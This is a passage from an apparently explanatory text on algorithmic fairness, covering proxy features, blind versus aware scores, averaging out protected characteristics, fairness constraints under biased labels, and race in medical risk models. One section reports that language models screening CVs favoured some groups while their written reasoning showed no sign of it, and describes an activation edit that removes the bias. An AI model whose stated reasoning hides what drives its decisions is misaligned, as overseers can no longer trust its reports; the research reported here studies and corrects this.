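A more basic weakness of the adjustment is that the final model receives the adjusted feature along with the same inputs that determined the correction. If the model is flexible enough, it can learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature. The adjustment therefore makes the feature less revealing on its own but removes no information from the inputs as a whole. This may partly explain why accuracy falls so little.

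Sharma acknowledges that the test also misses features that reveal the group only in combination. The five features described earlier would all pass, because each match is only four times more common among members than among others, well below 19. Yet together they preserve 81% of the recorded gap. The experiments also measured accuracy on the recorded labels and did not test whether gaps between groups narrowed. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on parts of the method.

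### When a person acts on the score

So far, the firm has applied the model's predictions automatically. In many hospitals, courts and banks, a person sees the prediction before deciding, and usually knows the sex and often the race of whoever is being assessed. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that in such cases a score that omits the characteristic can leave a gap between groups that a score using it would have narrowed.

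In their model, a decision-maker starts with a belief about how well each group performs, then sees one of two scores. The blind score is a single average for everyone with the same other features, while the aware score is a separate average for each group. The data behind the scores are unbiased. If an institution applied the scores directly, the blind score would produce no gap between people who differ only in their group, and the aware score would on average reproduce the true gap.

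Suppose a manager believes that 60% of men and 40% of women would do a job well, when the true figure is 60% for both. The manager can learn from a blind score of 60% that the average is 60% rather than 50%, but not how men and women differ. A manager who trusts the score completely will therefore raise both estimates by 10 points, to 70% for men and 50% for women, which leaves the gap at 20 points. Separate scores of 60% for each group would remove the gap.

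Most people would give their own beliefs some weight as well. Let m be the gap the manager believes in, t the true gap, and s the weight the manager gives to the score. In the simplest version of the model, with two groups of equal size,

gap with a blind score = m

gap with an aware score = (1 − s)m + st, on average

s = nτ² / (nτ² + 2σ²)

Here n is the number of past cases behind the score, τ² measures how unsure the manager is about each group's average, and σ² is the variation between individuals. The weight approaches 1 as n grows. If the manager gives equal weight to the score and the prior belief, the aware score reduces the 20-point gap to 10.

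Gillis and colleagues prove that the result holds for more general beliefs. If the decision-maker overestimates a real difference between the groups and there is enough data, the aware score leads to a smaller gap and more accurate decisions than the blind one. This removes the usual conflict, in which dropping the characteristic narrows the gap but makes predictions less accurate.

The theorem is about mistaken beliefs. It doesn't cover a manager who knows that women do the job equally well but prefers not to hire them, or one whose beliefs no evidence could change. It also assumes that the manager understands what each score means and updates their beliefs correctly, which is hard for someone with many applications to review.

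In the model, dropping the characteristic can also improve accuracy for a reason unrelated to bias. Separate group averages rest on fewer cases each, so they are noisier. When the scores are applied directly, the blind score is more accurate if the true gap between groups is smaller than 2σ/√n. For a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, σ is about 0.5, so with 100 past cases the firm does better to ignore a true gap of less than about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 cases, the threshold falls to about 1 point.

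The main result changes if the labels are biased. Gillis and colleagues leave that case for future work, but note that excluding the characteristic may then correct the bias. By their reasoning, with plenty of data, an aware score pulls the manager towards the recorded gap instead of the true one. In the two-group example, the recorded gap is 20 points and the true gap is zero. A manager who believes in a 30-point gap would move to 20 after seeing the aware scores, which is an improvement, but one who believes in a 5-point gap would also move to 20, picking up the supervisors' prejudice from the model. The blind score would have left the two managers at 30 and 5. Whether to show people an aware score therefore depends on whether the records or the people who use the score are more biased.

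To test the theory, Gillis and colleagues recruited 1,241 people online and paid them according to how accurately they guessed other people's scores on a short maths test. The participants made 14,248 guesses. For each test-taker, they saw the person's age, gender and education, along with the average score of a comparison group. The researchers randomly varied whether this group included both genders or only the test-taker's own, and whether it was matched on age, on age and education, or on neither.

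Women had done slightly better than men on the test. When the averages combined men and women, participants guessed that men had done better. When there were separate averages for men and women, the difference between participants' guesses for the two groups was indistinguishable from zero. The separate averages favoured women, so using them directly would have produced a gap in their favour that the participants' guesses did not have.

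This looks like what the theory predicts, but it had a different cause. The results above are weighted to reflect the real test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had a four-year degree. Participants with the blind averages rated men and women of the same age and education about equally, whereas the theory assumes they would underrate the women. The participants had apparently misunderstood how education related to test scores for each gender, and because fewer of the women had degrees, this lowered their guesses for women overall.

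In this matched comparison, the separate averages made participants rate women higher than men. Their guesses moved closer to the actual scores, but the gap between their guesses for otherwise similar men and women widened. Whether the guesses became fairer depends on whether a fair guess should be equal for people with similar profiles or close to their true performance. Gillis and colleagues call the experiment "preliminary and incomplete", and guessing strangers' test scores online is very different from deciding whom to hire or release.

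Gillis and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on American "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. Racial discrimination in callbacks increased after the question was removed, plausibly because some employers began to guess at criminal records from race. The policies removed a feature correlated with race, not race itself. Gillis and colleagues expect the same problem when a developer removes close proxies from a score, because the person reading the score has less evidence about how the groups really differ and so relies more on what they already believed.

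## Methods that use the characteristic in training but not in the prediction

If a firm drops the protected characteristic from its model, the weight on neighbourhood absorbs the characteristic's effect. Dropping neighbourhood too would discard any information it carries about people's work. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that removes proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning contentious inputs such as zip codes.

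### Fitting with the characteristic, then averaging it out

The firm first trains an aware model. Since the characteristic is an input, it gets its own weight, and the neighbourhood keeps only the weight it has earned. When the firm comes to make predictions, it ignores each applicant's own group and enters the same value for everyone, usually the first group's share of the population. With the linear model from the previous section, the prediction is

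k + wN + cp

Here w is the neighbourhood's own effect on the records, c is the recorded difference between the groups within a neighbourhood, and p is the first group's share.

In the two-group example, where the true rate is 60% for both groups but the recorded rates are 60% and 40%, the aware model has k = 0.40, w = 0 and c = 0.20. With p set to one half, the prediction is 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 for everyone in both the north and the south. These predictions have a mean squared error of 0.01 against the true rates, compared with 0.0136 for the blind model that uses neighbourhood and 0.02 for the original aware model.

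The method also works if northerners really succeed 20 percentage points more often than southerners. It predicts 0.60 in the north, where the true rate is 0.70, and 0.40 in the south, where the true rate is 0.50. Its error is still 0.01, compared with 0.0136 for the blind model with the neighbourhood and 0.02 for the blind model without it.

The prediction is still 10 points too low for everyone, and the firm cannot detect this from the recorded labels. The labels would be the same if supervisors had judged the second group fairly and overrated the first by 20 points. The true rate would then be 40% for both groups, and a prediction of 0.50 would be 10 points too high. If the firm knew that its supervisors had judged the first group fairly, it could enter everyone as a member of that group and predict 0.60, which would be correct. By choosing which value to enter, the firm is in effect assuming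 whose labels are correct. As before, a shared error can change who is selected if the firm uses a fixed cut-off, but not if it fills a fixed number of places.

*Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination* (Zhu, 2024) calls this kind of rule "mistaken identity" because the decision-maker has to act as though everyone had the same identity, possibly a blended one.

### When averaging is more accurate than dropping

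Averaging takes the whole difference between the groups out of the predictions, including any part of it that is real. The algebra behind the twofold rule shows when this is a good trade. As before, t is the true difference between the groups. Suppose that c, t and the bias don't vary with the other inputs. Let V be the variance of the first group's share across the combinations of other inputs. The share is 0.8 in the north and 0.2 in the south, so V is 0.09. Then

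blind error − averaged error = V·c·(c − 2t)

aware error − averaged error = p(1 − p)·c·(c − 2t)

Both differences are positive when c is more than twice t. The averaged model is then the most accurate of the three and the aware model the least accurate. The order reverses when the recorded difference is less than twice the true one and favours the same group. A blind model with proxies is always in between, because the proxies restore part of the recorded difference.

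| True rates | Recorded rates | Aware model's true error | Blind model's true error, with neighbourhood | Averaged model's true error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 60% and 40% | 0.02000 | 0.01360 | 0.01000 |
| 60% and 55% | 60% and 52% | 0.00045 | 0.00071 | 0.00085 |

Someone who prefers averaging for its accuracy therefore assumes that bias explains more than half of the recorded difference, just like someone who drops the column. Averaging also has little advantage over dropping the column when the proxies are weak, because V is then close to zero.

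### Insurance prices

Insurers have developed the same idea for a different reason. A claim is the very thing an insurer wants to predict, so label bias is usually a minor problem. But the law may forbid an insurer to charge men and women different prices, as it does in the European Union, and a blind price can still charge for sex indirectly. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, explain how. Like any blind prediction, the blind price is a weighted average, and it leans towards the men's price when a customer's other features suggest a man. The "discrimination-free" price uses fixed weights instead:

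discrimination-free price = Σₐ P*(a) · E[Y | X, A = a]

P* is a set of weights that is the same for every customer. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) notes that the two prices are equal if the characteristic adds no information about claims beyond the other features.

According to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), the most natural weights are the groups' shares of all customers, but other choices can be justified, for example to make the prices unbiased. Suppose half of an insurer's customers drive sports cars, and 80% of those drivers are men. The other half drive ordinary cars, and 20% of them are men. Among sports-car drivers, men cost the insurer $900 a year and women $500. Among drivers of ordinary cars, men cost $400 and women $300. The average customer costs $570. With equal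 weights for men and women, the insurer would charge $700 for a sports car and $350 for an ordinary one, an average of $525, and would lose $45 per customer. It would break even with a weight of 68% on men, which gives prices of $772 and $368. The blind prices would be $820 and $320.

If the recorded difference in costs between men and women is real, averaging predicts claims less accurately than either alternative. An insurer that uses averaging gives up accuracy because it thinks customers' prices should not depend on their sex.

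The discrimination-free price can also fail standard tests of fairness between groups. Lindholm and colleagues describe a portfolio in which average claims depend on a single permitted feature that is weakly correlated with the protected characteristic. A price based on that feature alone violates demographic parity, equalized odds and a strict version of calibration, even though it seems hard to object to. It fails strict calibration only because claims vary more in some groups than in others. People who pay the same price have the same average claims whatever their group, so the price is calibrated in the ordinary sense.

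Pope and Sydnor's framework can also detect proxies. An analyst fits the model with and without the characteristic and checks how much each input's weight changes. In the two-group example, the neighbourhood's weight rises from 0 to 0.12 when the analyst removes the group column. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied this test to prices quoted by 34 car insurers in Illinois. The usual formula for statistical error flagged none of them, but it treats the two fits as independent even though both use the same list of prices. With a corrected formula, the change was statistically significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it was large enough to count as proxy discrimination by the researchers' standard. The data describe zip codes rather than customers, and Huang and Hooker present the result to illustrate the method, not to judge any insurer. They also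 warn that a fair model of costs doesn't guarantee fair prices, because an insurer may then adjust its prices based on what customers are willing to pay.

### Recovering the truth from discriminatory labels

Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2019), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, apply averaging to biased labels and prove that it works under certain conditions. They choose the weights that make the averaged predictions fit the training labels best. Suppose the recorded label equals a fair judgment based on the permitted inputs, plus an amount that depends only on the person's group, plus random noise. With enough data and a suitable model, the method then recovers the fair judgment, apart from a constant that is the same for everyone.

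Grabowicz and colleagues call that constant practically irrelevant because it doesn't change how people compare with one another. It doesn't affect a ranking, but it can change decisions that use a fixed cut-off.

The more restrictive assumption is that the bias depends only on the group. Suppose instead that supervisors are unfair only to women who have taken a career break. Everyone has a 60% chance of doing good work, but supervisors rate these women as if their chance were 40%. The aware model learns these ratings correctly. Averaging its predictions equally over men and women gives 0.50 for anyone with a career break and 0.60 for anyone without one. Men and women are now treated equally, but people who took a break still get lower predictions because of the supervisors' prejudice.

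Grabowicz and colleagues also tested the method on predicting whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. They balanced the photographs by sex and hair colour, then changed the labels of half the blond men in the training set to "not blond". A network trained on these photographs did badly, especially on blond men. Sex was not one of its inputs, but it had used features such as face shape as proxies for sex.

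The researchers gave the network each person's sex by drawing coloured boxes in the corners of the training photographs, green for women and blue for men. The network could then attribute the missing blond men to the blue boxes instead of to men's faces. For each new photograph, the researchers averaged the network's predictions with green boxes and with blue boxes. The errors fell almost to the level of a network trained on the correct labels. Boxes much narrower than 10 pixels worked less well, presumably because the network didn't rely on them enough.

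This is good evidence that averaging can work even when the bias is more complicated than the theorem allows. But the researchers had balanced the data to make blond hair equally common in both sexes, so the whole recorded difference between the sexes was bias. On two real datasets, one of rearrests in Florida and one of loans in Germany, averaging gave similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups to dropping the characteristic, but nobody knows the true labels in those datasets.

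### Fairness constraints as a correction for bias

A firm could also restrict training to models that satisfy some measure of fairness. Researchers usually expect this to reduce accuracy, because it rules out some models. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that if the data are biased in certain ways, the right fairness constraint can lead to the most accurate model possible.

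In their setup, the first group's records are accurate. The second group's records can be wrong because good and bad candidates are missing at different rates, or because supervisors mark some good candidates as bad. The constraint is equal opportunity, which requires the model to accept the same share of good candidates in both groups. The firm has to measure that share with the biased labels because it has no others.

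Suppose two groups each have 100 people, 50 of them with high test scores. In both groups, 45 of the high scorers and 5 of the low scorers would do good work, so the best rule is to accept the high scorers. Supervisors then mark 60% of the second group's good workers as bad. Only 18 of that group's 50 high scorers and 2 of its 50 low scorers now have good ratings. A model that simply fits these labels will reject the entire second group.

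The equal opportunity constraint prevents this. The best rule accepts 90% of the first group's good workers (45 of 50) and 90% of the people in the second group with good ratings (18 of 20). The rates match because the supervisors were equally unfair to high and low scorers, so the best rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased labels. A model that rejects everyone in the second group can satisfy it only by also rejecting all of the first group's good workers.

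| Rule | Errors against the recorded labels | Errors against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the first group's high scorers only | 30 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Accept high scorers in both groups | 44 of 200 | 20 of 200 |
| Reject everyone | 70 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

The constraint excludes the rule in the top row, and of the rules it permits, the one in the middle row has the fewest recorded errors. The firm's recorded accuracy would therefore fall from 85% to 78%, while its true accuracy would rise from 70% to 90%.

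The general theorem has two conditions. Let r be the second group's share of the population and η the share of people for whom the best rule is wrong. Let β₁ and β₀ be the chances that a good or a bad candidate from the second group stays in the data, and ν the chance that supervisors mark a good one as bad. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₁(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₀] > 0

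(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₀ − ηβ₁(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that the best rule has fewer recorded errors than rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it has fewer than accepting everyone. Both are easier to meet when the second group is small, because most records then come from the first group, whose records are unbiased. If the second group is at most a third of the population and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people, both conditions hold no matter how severe the bias is.

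Other constraints are less reliable. Equalized odds also requires equal error rates among bad candidates, and the best rule appears to fail this test when labels are wrong. In the example, the rule accepts 10% of the people with bad ratings in the first group and 40% in the second, many of whom are good workers whom the supervisors marked down. Grabowicz and colleagues found the same weakness in their tests on photographs, where a correction for equalized odds produced the smallest gap in selection rates but the most errors on true hair colour of any method they tried.

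Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity. In their counterexample, some people are missing from the data, which changes the share of the second group that the best rule accepts. If supervisors mislabel people but nobody is missing, demographic parity does find the best rule in the example above, because that rule accepts half of each group.

The firm could also leave the model unconstrained and count each good rating in the second group four times, which would make good ratings as common there as in the first group. This works in the example, but it can fail when some people are missing from the data and others are mislabeled. Suppose a quarter of the second group would do good work. If supervisors rate half of those good workers as bad, and two thirds of the people who would do bad work never enter the data, a quarter of the remaining records still have good ratings, so the firm would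 not see anything to correct.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Good candidates must actually be equally common in both groups, and the best rule must be equally accurate for each. If only 20 of the second group's 100 members had high scores, 18 of those and 8 of the low scorers would do good work. The best rule would then accept 69% of the group's good workers and 90% of the first group's, so the constraint would rule it out even with perfect labels. The supervisors' bias must also be unrelated to the inputs. If they were unfair only to high scorers, the second group would have 23 good ratings, and the best rule would appear to accept 78% of its good workers. The proof also assumes unlimited data and allows a separate rule for each group, so the final model may need to know or infer an applicant's group. The model in the example didn't need to only because the same test-score cut-off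 was best for everyone.

### Judging accuracy by unbiased labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested the same idea by simulation in *Unlocking Fairness*. Like Kilbertus, they objected to measuring how much accuracy a fairer model loses against labels that may be biased. They generated data with unbiased labels, added varying amounts of bias, and trained ordinary and fairness-adjusted models on the result. One adjustment penalised any difference between the groups' average predictions, which requires knowing people's groups only during training.

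The fairer models were sometimes less accurate than the ordinary model when measured against the biased labels, as earlier research had found, but they were more accurate when measured against the unbiased labels. This advantage grew with the amount of bias.

Wick and colleagues admit that their argument can seem circular because they assumed that the groups were truly equal. They defend it by pointing out that a model that guesses at random is also fair, so fairness doesn't guarantee accuracy. They also ran a test without the assumption, using as the truth the Florida rearrest records, in which rearrest rates differ by race. The fairness adjustments made the models less accurate when there was little added bias and more accurate when there was enough of it. The twofold rule describes the same pattern for dropping the characteristic.

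Enforcing fairness on the training data also caused a problem in the simulations. When the researchers removed some of the disadvantaged group's successful cases from those data, two of the adjusted models overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. The model that applied the penalty to a separate, representative set of unlabeled people stayed fair and accurate.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) use the same Florida records in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* to make a similar case about COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use. They argue that fairness constraints need not make predictions of reoffending less accurate, because rearrests reflect racial disparities in policing. They also say that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate, and that reliable data exist only on who gets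 arrested.

Without data on who offends, nobody can show that a constraint made predictions of offending more accurate, and the claim that groups offend at equal rates is an assumption. The evidence about arrests described earlier makes this assumption more plausible for drug offences than for violent crime.

### Writing down how the label errs

Averaging and fairness constraints rely on a general belief that the groups are equal or nearly so, while a measurement model relies on a specific belief about how the errors arise. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, by Jonas Mikhaeil, Andrew Gelman and Philip Greengard, illustrates this with diabetes. Surveys record whether a doctor has diagnosed someone, but an estimated 29% of Americans with diabetes and no health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

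Suppose 10% of each group really has diabetes. The records will then show 7.1% for the uninsured and 8.4% for the insured, and an aware model will predict a lower risk for the uninsured. Anyone who knows what share of cases is recorded in each group can correct the error by dividing 7.1% by 0.71 and 8.4% by 0.84, which gives 10% for both groups.

The full model does this for individuals. It assumes that everyone has an unobserved level of severity and that people above a certain level have diabetes. It also assumes that doctors diagnose diabetes only above a higher level, which is higher still for people without insurance. The software then estimates the severities that best explain the recorded diagnoses. The diagnoses alone can't determine how much higher the level for diagnosis is for uninsured people, so the researchers set that difference using the published percentages.

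Mikhaeil and colleagues checked the predictions against blood tests from the same survey. Ordinary models underestimated the risk with or without insurance status, and including it made the predictions worse. The measurement model was more accurate than either, and close to a model trained on the blood tests themselves. Insurance status is not a protected characteristic, but the same method would apply if doctors missed more cases in one racial group.

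In the hiring example, supervisors overlook a third of the second group's good workers. A firm that knew this could divide that group's recorded 40% by two thirds and predict 60% for both groups, with no error. If it wrongly believed that supervisors overlook half, it would predict 80% for the second group, and its error would be 0.02, the same as if it had trusted the labels. If it believed that they overlook a fifth, it would predict 50%, with an error of 0.005. The correction can therefore be better than averaging even when the firm's estimate is inaccurate, but a large overestimate of the bias can be as harmful as ignoring it.

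Mikhaeil and colleagues found the same sensitivity with the arrest equations discussed earlier, in which police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods for the same offending. They gave their model nearly correct values for two quantities that cannot be estimated from arrest records: how strongly offending leads to arrest and how strongly neighbourhood is related to offending. They also assumed they knew how much offending varies between people in the same neighbourhood. The model then predicted offending better than the regressions with and without neighbourhood, and its errors were unrelated to policing. Its accuracy fell when the values were wrong, and a wrong value for the link between neighbourhood and offending also brought back systematic errors against some neighbourhoods.

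For diabetes, researchers can learn the right values by testing the blood of people who have no diagnosis. Mikhaeil and colleagues concede that crime has no equivalent test, so every prediction of offending depends on prior beliefs about it. An analyst can at least vary the assumed values and see how much the predictions change, which an ordinary regression doesn't easily allow. The method may also break the rule that the prediction should not use the characteristic, because if the corrected rates still differ between groups, the most accurate prediction for a person depends on their group.

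### Removing race and gender inside a language model

Some employers now give applicants' CVs to a language model and ask whom to interview. A CV has no separate column for race or gender that developers could delete, and the model can infer either from a name or a college. Developers can ask the model to disregard these characteristics, but Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that such instructions are unreliable.

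Researchers gave models current in 2025 the same real CVs under different names, along with one of four warnings against discrimination. With a simple prompt, the differences in interview rates were close to zero. When the researchers added a description of the company or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, differences of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this. One model's decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, but neither appeared in its reasoning.

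Karvonen and Marks then altered four openly available models from the inside. As a language model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers gave the models short invented scenarios about people of known race and gender, and calculated the average activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, such as the direction from "male" to "female". When the model later reads a CV, the software moves every set of activations to the midpoint along that direction:

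v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The rest of the activations stay the same. This resembles the averaging in the hiring model because the researchers use people's groups to find the effect and then give everyone the same intermediate value.

The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. It removed most of the models' preference for candidates linked to two historically Black colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using other clues. In earlier work that Karvonen and Marks cite, Nguyen and Tan had removed only about half of the bias in two smaller models, and their correction didn't work well on differently worded prompts.

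To check for side effects, Karvonen and Marks gave the models a general knowledge exam before and after the edit.

| Model | Exam score before | Exam score after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

In settings where a model had shown no bias, the edit changed its overall acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points. A cruder version, which set the direction to zero instead of the midpoint, stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving usable answers.

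None of these figures measures how well the models choose employees, because nobody followed the candidates to see who would have done the job well. An exam score shows only that a model still works. The edit assumes that two people with the same CV are equally good candidates whatever their race or gender. If women with a given CV had overcome obstacles that the CV doesn't show, a preference for them might be accurate, and removing it would make the choices worse.

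The edit may also leave other effects of biased training data in place. A model that learned from biased hiring decisions to score applicants lower for career breaks could keep doing so after the edit removes its information about who is a woman. Averaging avoids this in the hiring example because the model has a sex column during training, so the career break doesn't absorb the effect of sex. Karvonen and Marks edit the model after training, so any weight its proxies absorbed may remain.

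## When keeping the characteristic corrects the data

Averaging sex out of a hiring model, or editing race out of a language model, means that two people with the same file get the same prediction. The predictions get worse if people with the same file really differ by group. The clearest examples come from medicine, where a blood test can show who is ill whether or not a doctor has noticed.

### Diabetes screening with and without race

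About one in ten Americans has type 2 diabetes. People who are diagnosed early can manage it with drugs, diet and exercise. But testing takes time and money, so doctors recommend it only for people at moderate risk or higher. Research by Aggarwal and others suggests that a test is usually worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%.

In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained two models to estimate this risk, using data on about 18,000 adults from a national health survey that includes a blood test. The blind model used age and body mass index (BMI), and the aware model added race and ethnicity. Goel and Nyarko worked on both this paper and the theorem about when dropping an input helps, so the two results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

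The blind model underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients. It gives a 30-year-old Asian patient with a BMI of 21.5 a risk of 1.15% and so recommends no test, but close to 2% of Asian patients with that score have diabetes. It gives a 40-year-old White patient with a BMI of 20.5 a risk of 1.9% and recommends a test, although only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes. Nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would have a test they could expect to be better off without. The aware model does not make these systematic errors.

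The aware model puts 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients above the cut-off, a selection-rate gap of 17 points. Closing this gap would leave both groups worse off. If the riskiest 85% of each group were tested, the cut-off would fall to about 1% for White patients and rise to about 2.5% for Asian patients, so an Asian patient with a 2% risk would not be tested. The programme misses 1.7% of White patients with diabetes and under 0.1% of Asian patients with diabetes, and equalising these rates would require almost the same cut-offs as testing 85% of each group.

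Adding more inputs doesn't remove the need for race here. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) gave a race-blind model ten more facts about each person, including waist size, family history of diabetes, income, health insurance and whether they could reliably afford food, but its predictions were still wrong in the same way.

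Chohlas-Wood and colleagues mention a similar pattern in criminal justice, where risk scores that ignore sex tend to overestimate women's chances of reoffending. A court that uses such a score may jail women who are much less likely to reoffend than the score suggests. Records of reoffending usually depend on arrests, so some of the recorded difference between men and women could reflect lenient policing of women. By the twofold rule, dropping sex would make the predictions more accurate only if leniency accounted for more than half of that difference.

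### What the better predictions are worth

A large improvement in predictions can have a small effect on patients. In their diabetes study, Coots and colleagues set the cost of a test at 1 and the benefit of detecting a case at 70, so a test is worth 70r − 1 to someone whose risk is r. Using race added an average of 0.015 per person, or $1.50 if a test costs $100 in money and time.

| Group | Patients who get the same recommendation from both models | Average gain from using race |
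|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | $7.77 |
| White | 93% | $1.60 |
| Hispanic | 96% | $0.05 |
| Black | 97% | $0.04 |

The gains are small because few recommendations change, and those that do are for people whose risk is close to the cut-off, for whom a test makes little difference. Even the Asian patients whose recommendation changes gain just under $50 each. The blind model underestimates Black patients' risk, but they gain almost nothing because most of them are above the cut-off in both models.

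Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, found much the same for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Between 95% and 98% of people would get the same recommendation whether or not the model used race. For heart disease, if treating one person who needs it counts as a benefit of 1, a model without race produced a benefit of 388 per 10,000 people, and adding race increased that by 2. These figures depend on the assumption that the models with race are correct, so they cannot be used as evidence for it.

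Using race matters more when care is scarce, because the cut-off then depends on how many people can be treated, and those near it may have a great deal to gain from treatment. If only the quarter of people at highest risk of heart disease could have statins, using race would add a benefit of 80 per 10,000 Black patients to the 533 that a race-blind model already provides. If only the half of Americans at highest risk of diabetes could be tested, the advantage of using race would be about ten times as large for minority patients as it is without that limit.

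### When a diagnosis replaces the blood test

The diabetes survey also asked people whether a doctor had ever told them they had the disease. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on those answers alone, it underestimated everyone's risk, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race was an input. The likely reason is unequal access to care. Black patients, for example, see family doctors less often than White patients in similar health, so more of their cases go undiagnosed.

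A hospital that can train its model only on diagnoses should not necessarily drop race. Suppose that, among people of the same age and BMI, 10% of one group and 16% of an equally large group have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed only 9% of the first group and 12% of the second. The recorded difference is 3 percentage points and the true difference is 6, so by the twofold rule the hospital should keep race.

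| | First group | Second group | Mean squared error against the true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 16% | |
| Aware model | 9% | 12% | 0.00085 |
| Blind model | 10.5% | 10.5% | 0.00153 |

The label is biased against the second group because doctors miss a quarter of its cases but only a tenth of the first group's. This bias makes a real difference in risk between the groups look smaller, and dropping race removes that difference from the predictions. With a cut-off of 11%, the model that uses race would send the second group for tests, while the model without it would send nobody.

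The answer would change if the groups were equally likely to have diabetes, as in the earlier example of people with and without health insurance. Coots and colleagues (2025) warn that including race may worsen a model's errors if the apparent difference in risk comes from differences in who gets diagnosed.

### A family history that predicts for only one group

People with the same file can also differ in risk by group because one group's files are less complete. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a fifth of the people in each have a close relative with a certain cancer. These people have a 4% risk of getting it and everyone else has a 2% risk, so the average risk in both groups is 2.4%. But doctors have failed to record half of the second group's family histories.

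Of 100 people in the first group, 80 have no family history on file, and their risk is 2%. In the second group, 90 have none on file, but 10 of them have an affected relative, so the average risk of the 90 is 2.2%. A blind model predicts about 2.1% for anyone with no recorded history, which is slightly too high for the first group and too low for the second. An aware model predicts both risks correctly. Because of the missing histories, there is a true difference in risk between the groups among people with the same records, although the groups as a whole are equally at risk. If the label is sound, the recorded difference equals this true difference, and the hospital should keep the characteristic.

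In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson looked for this effect in colorectal cancer. They followed 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74, mostly recruited from community health centres in twelve southern states, of whom 69% were Black and 31% White. Over ten years, 1.5% of the Black participants and 1.3% of the White participants developed the cancer. But only 5.9% of the Black participants reported a family history of it, compared with 8.4% of the White participants, and 7.2% said they didn't know, compared with 4.4%.

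Among White participants of the same age, a reported family history multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.74. Among Black participants it multiplied them by 0.98, so it had almost no predictive value. Zink and colleagues then built two models with the inputs of a standard government risk calculator. One of them, the aware model, also had a term for race and another that let the weight on family history differ by race. The table gives each participant's odds of cancer relative to an otherwise similar White participant with no reported family history.

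| Participant | Relative odds in the blind model | Relative odds in the aware model |
|---|---|---|
| White, no family history reported | 1 | 1 |
| White, family history reported | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no family history reported | 1 | 1.38 |
| Black, family history reported | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The blind model's multiplier of 1.26 is a compromise that fits neither group. The model also underestimated Black participants' risk overall and overestimated White participants' risk. The aware model was better calibrated for both groups.

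The ranking improved very little. The AUC rose from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and from 0.606 to 0.613 overall, and the overall gain could be due to chance. But the Black share of the half of participants with the highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. Black participants made up 69% of the study and developed cancer more often than other participants, yet the blind model had underrepresented them in that half. The share could change this much because neither model separates people very well, with an AUC of about 0.61, so many people have similar predictions and a modest adjustment moves a lot of them across a cut-off.

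Missing family histories cannot explain all of this. For them alone to shrink a multiplier of 1.80 to 1.02 (the aware model's figure for Black participants), about 96% of the Black participants with no reported history would need to have one. Even at the most favourable end of the study's margin of error, that share would be nearly a fifth. Some participants may have reported family histories wrongly, or family history may predict less well for Black participants for another reason. The result held when Zink and colleagues added education, income and insurance, and when they coded family history and cancer in other ways. They accept that other causes may contribute, but still consider under-reporting an important one.

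Family history also explains little of the change in who counts as high-risk, since only 6.7% of participants reported any. Most of the change must come from the separate race term, which raises the odds by 38% for Black participants with no reported history. Zink and colleagues attribute this increase to several causes, including differences in screening, access to care and environment. The study is therefore better evidence that including race improved the predictions than that it did so by correcting a faulty input. Missed cancers are unlikely to reverse the finding that race improved the predictions. If surveys and registries miss more cancers among Black participants, the true difference is larger than recorded, and the case for keeping race is stronger.

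### How a harsher manager makes women look better

Selective labels create another kind of difference between people with the same file, because a prejudiced manager changes which women the firm has ratings for. Rambachan and Roth prove in only a few steps the result they call bias reversal, in which the model comes to favour the group the manager was prejudiced against.

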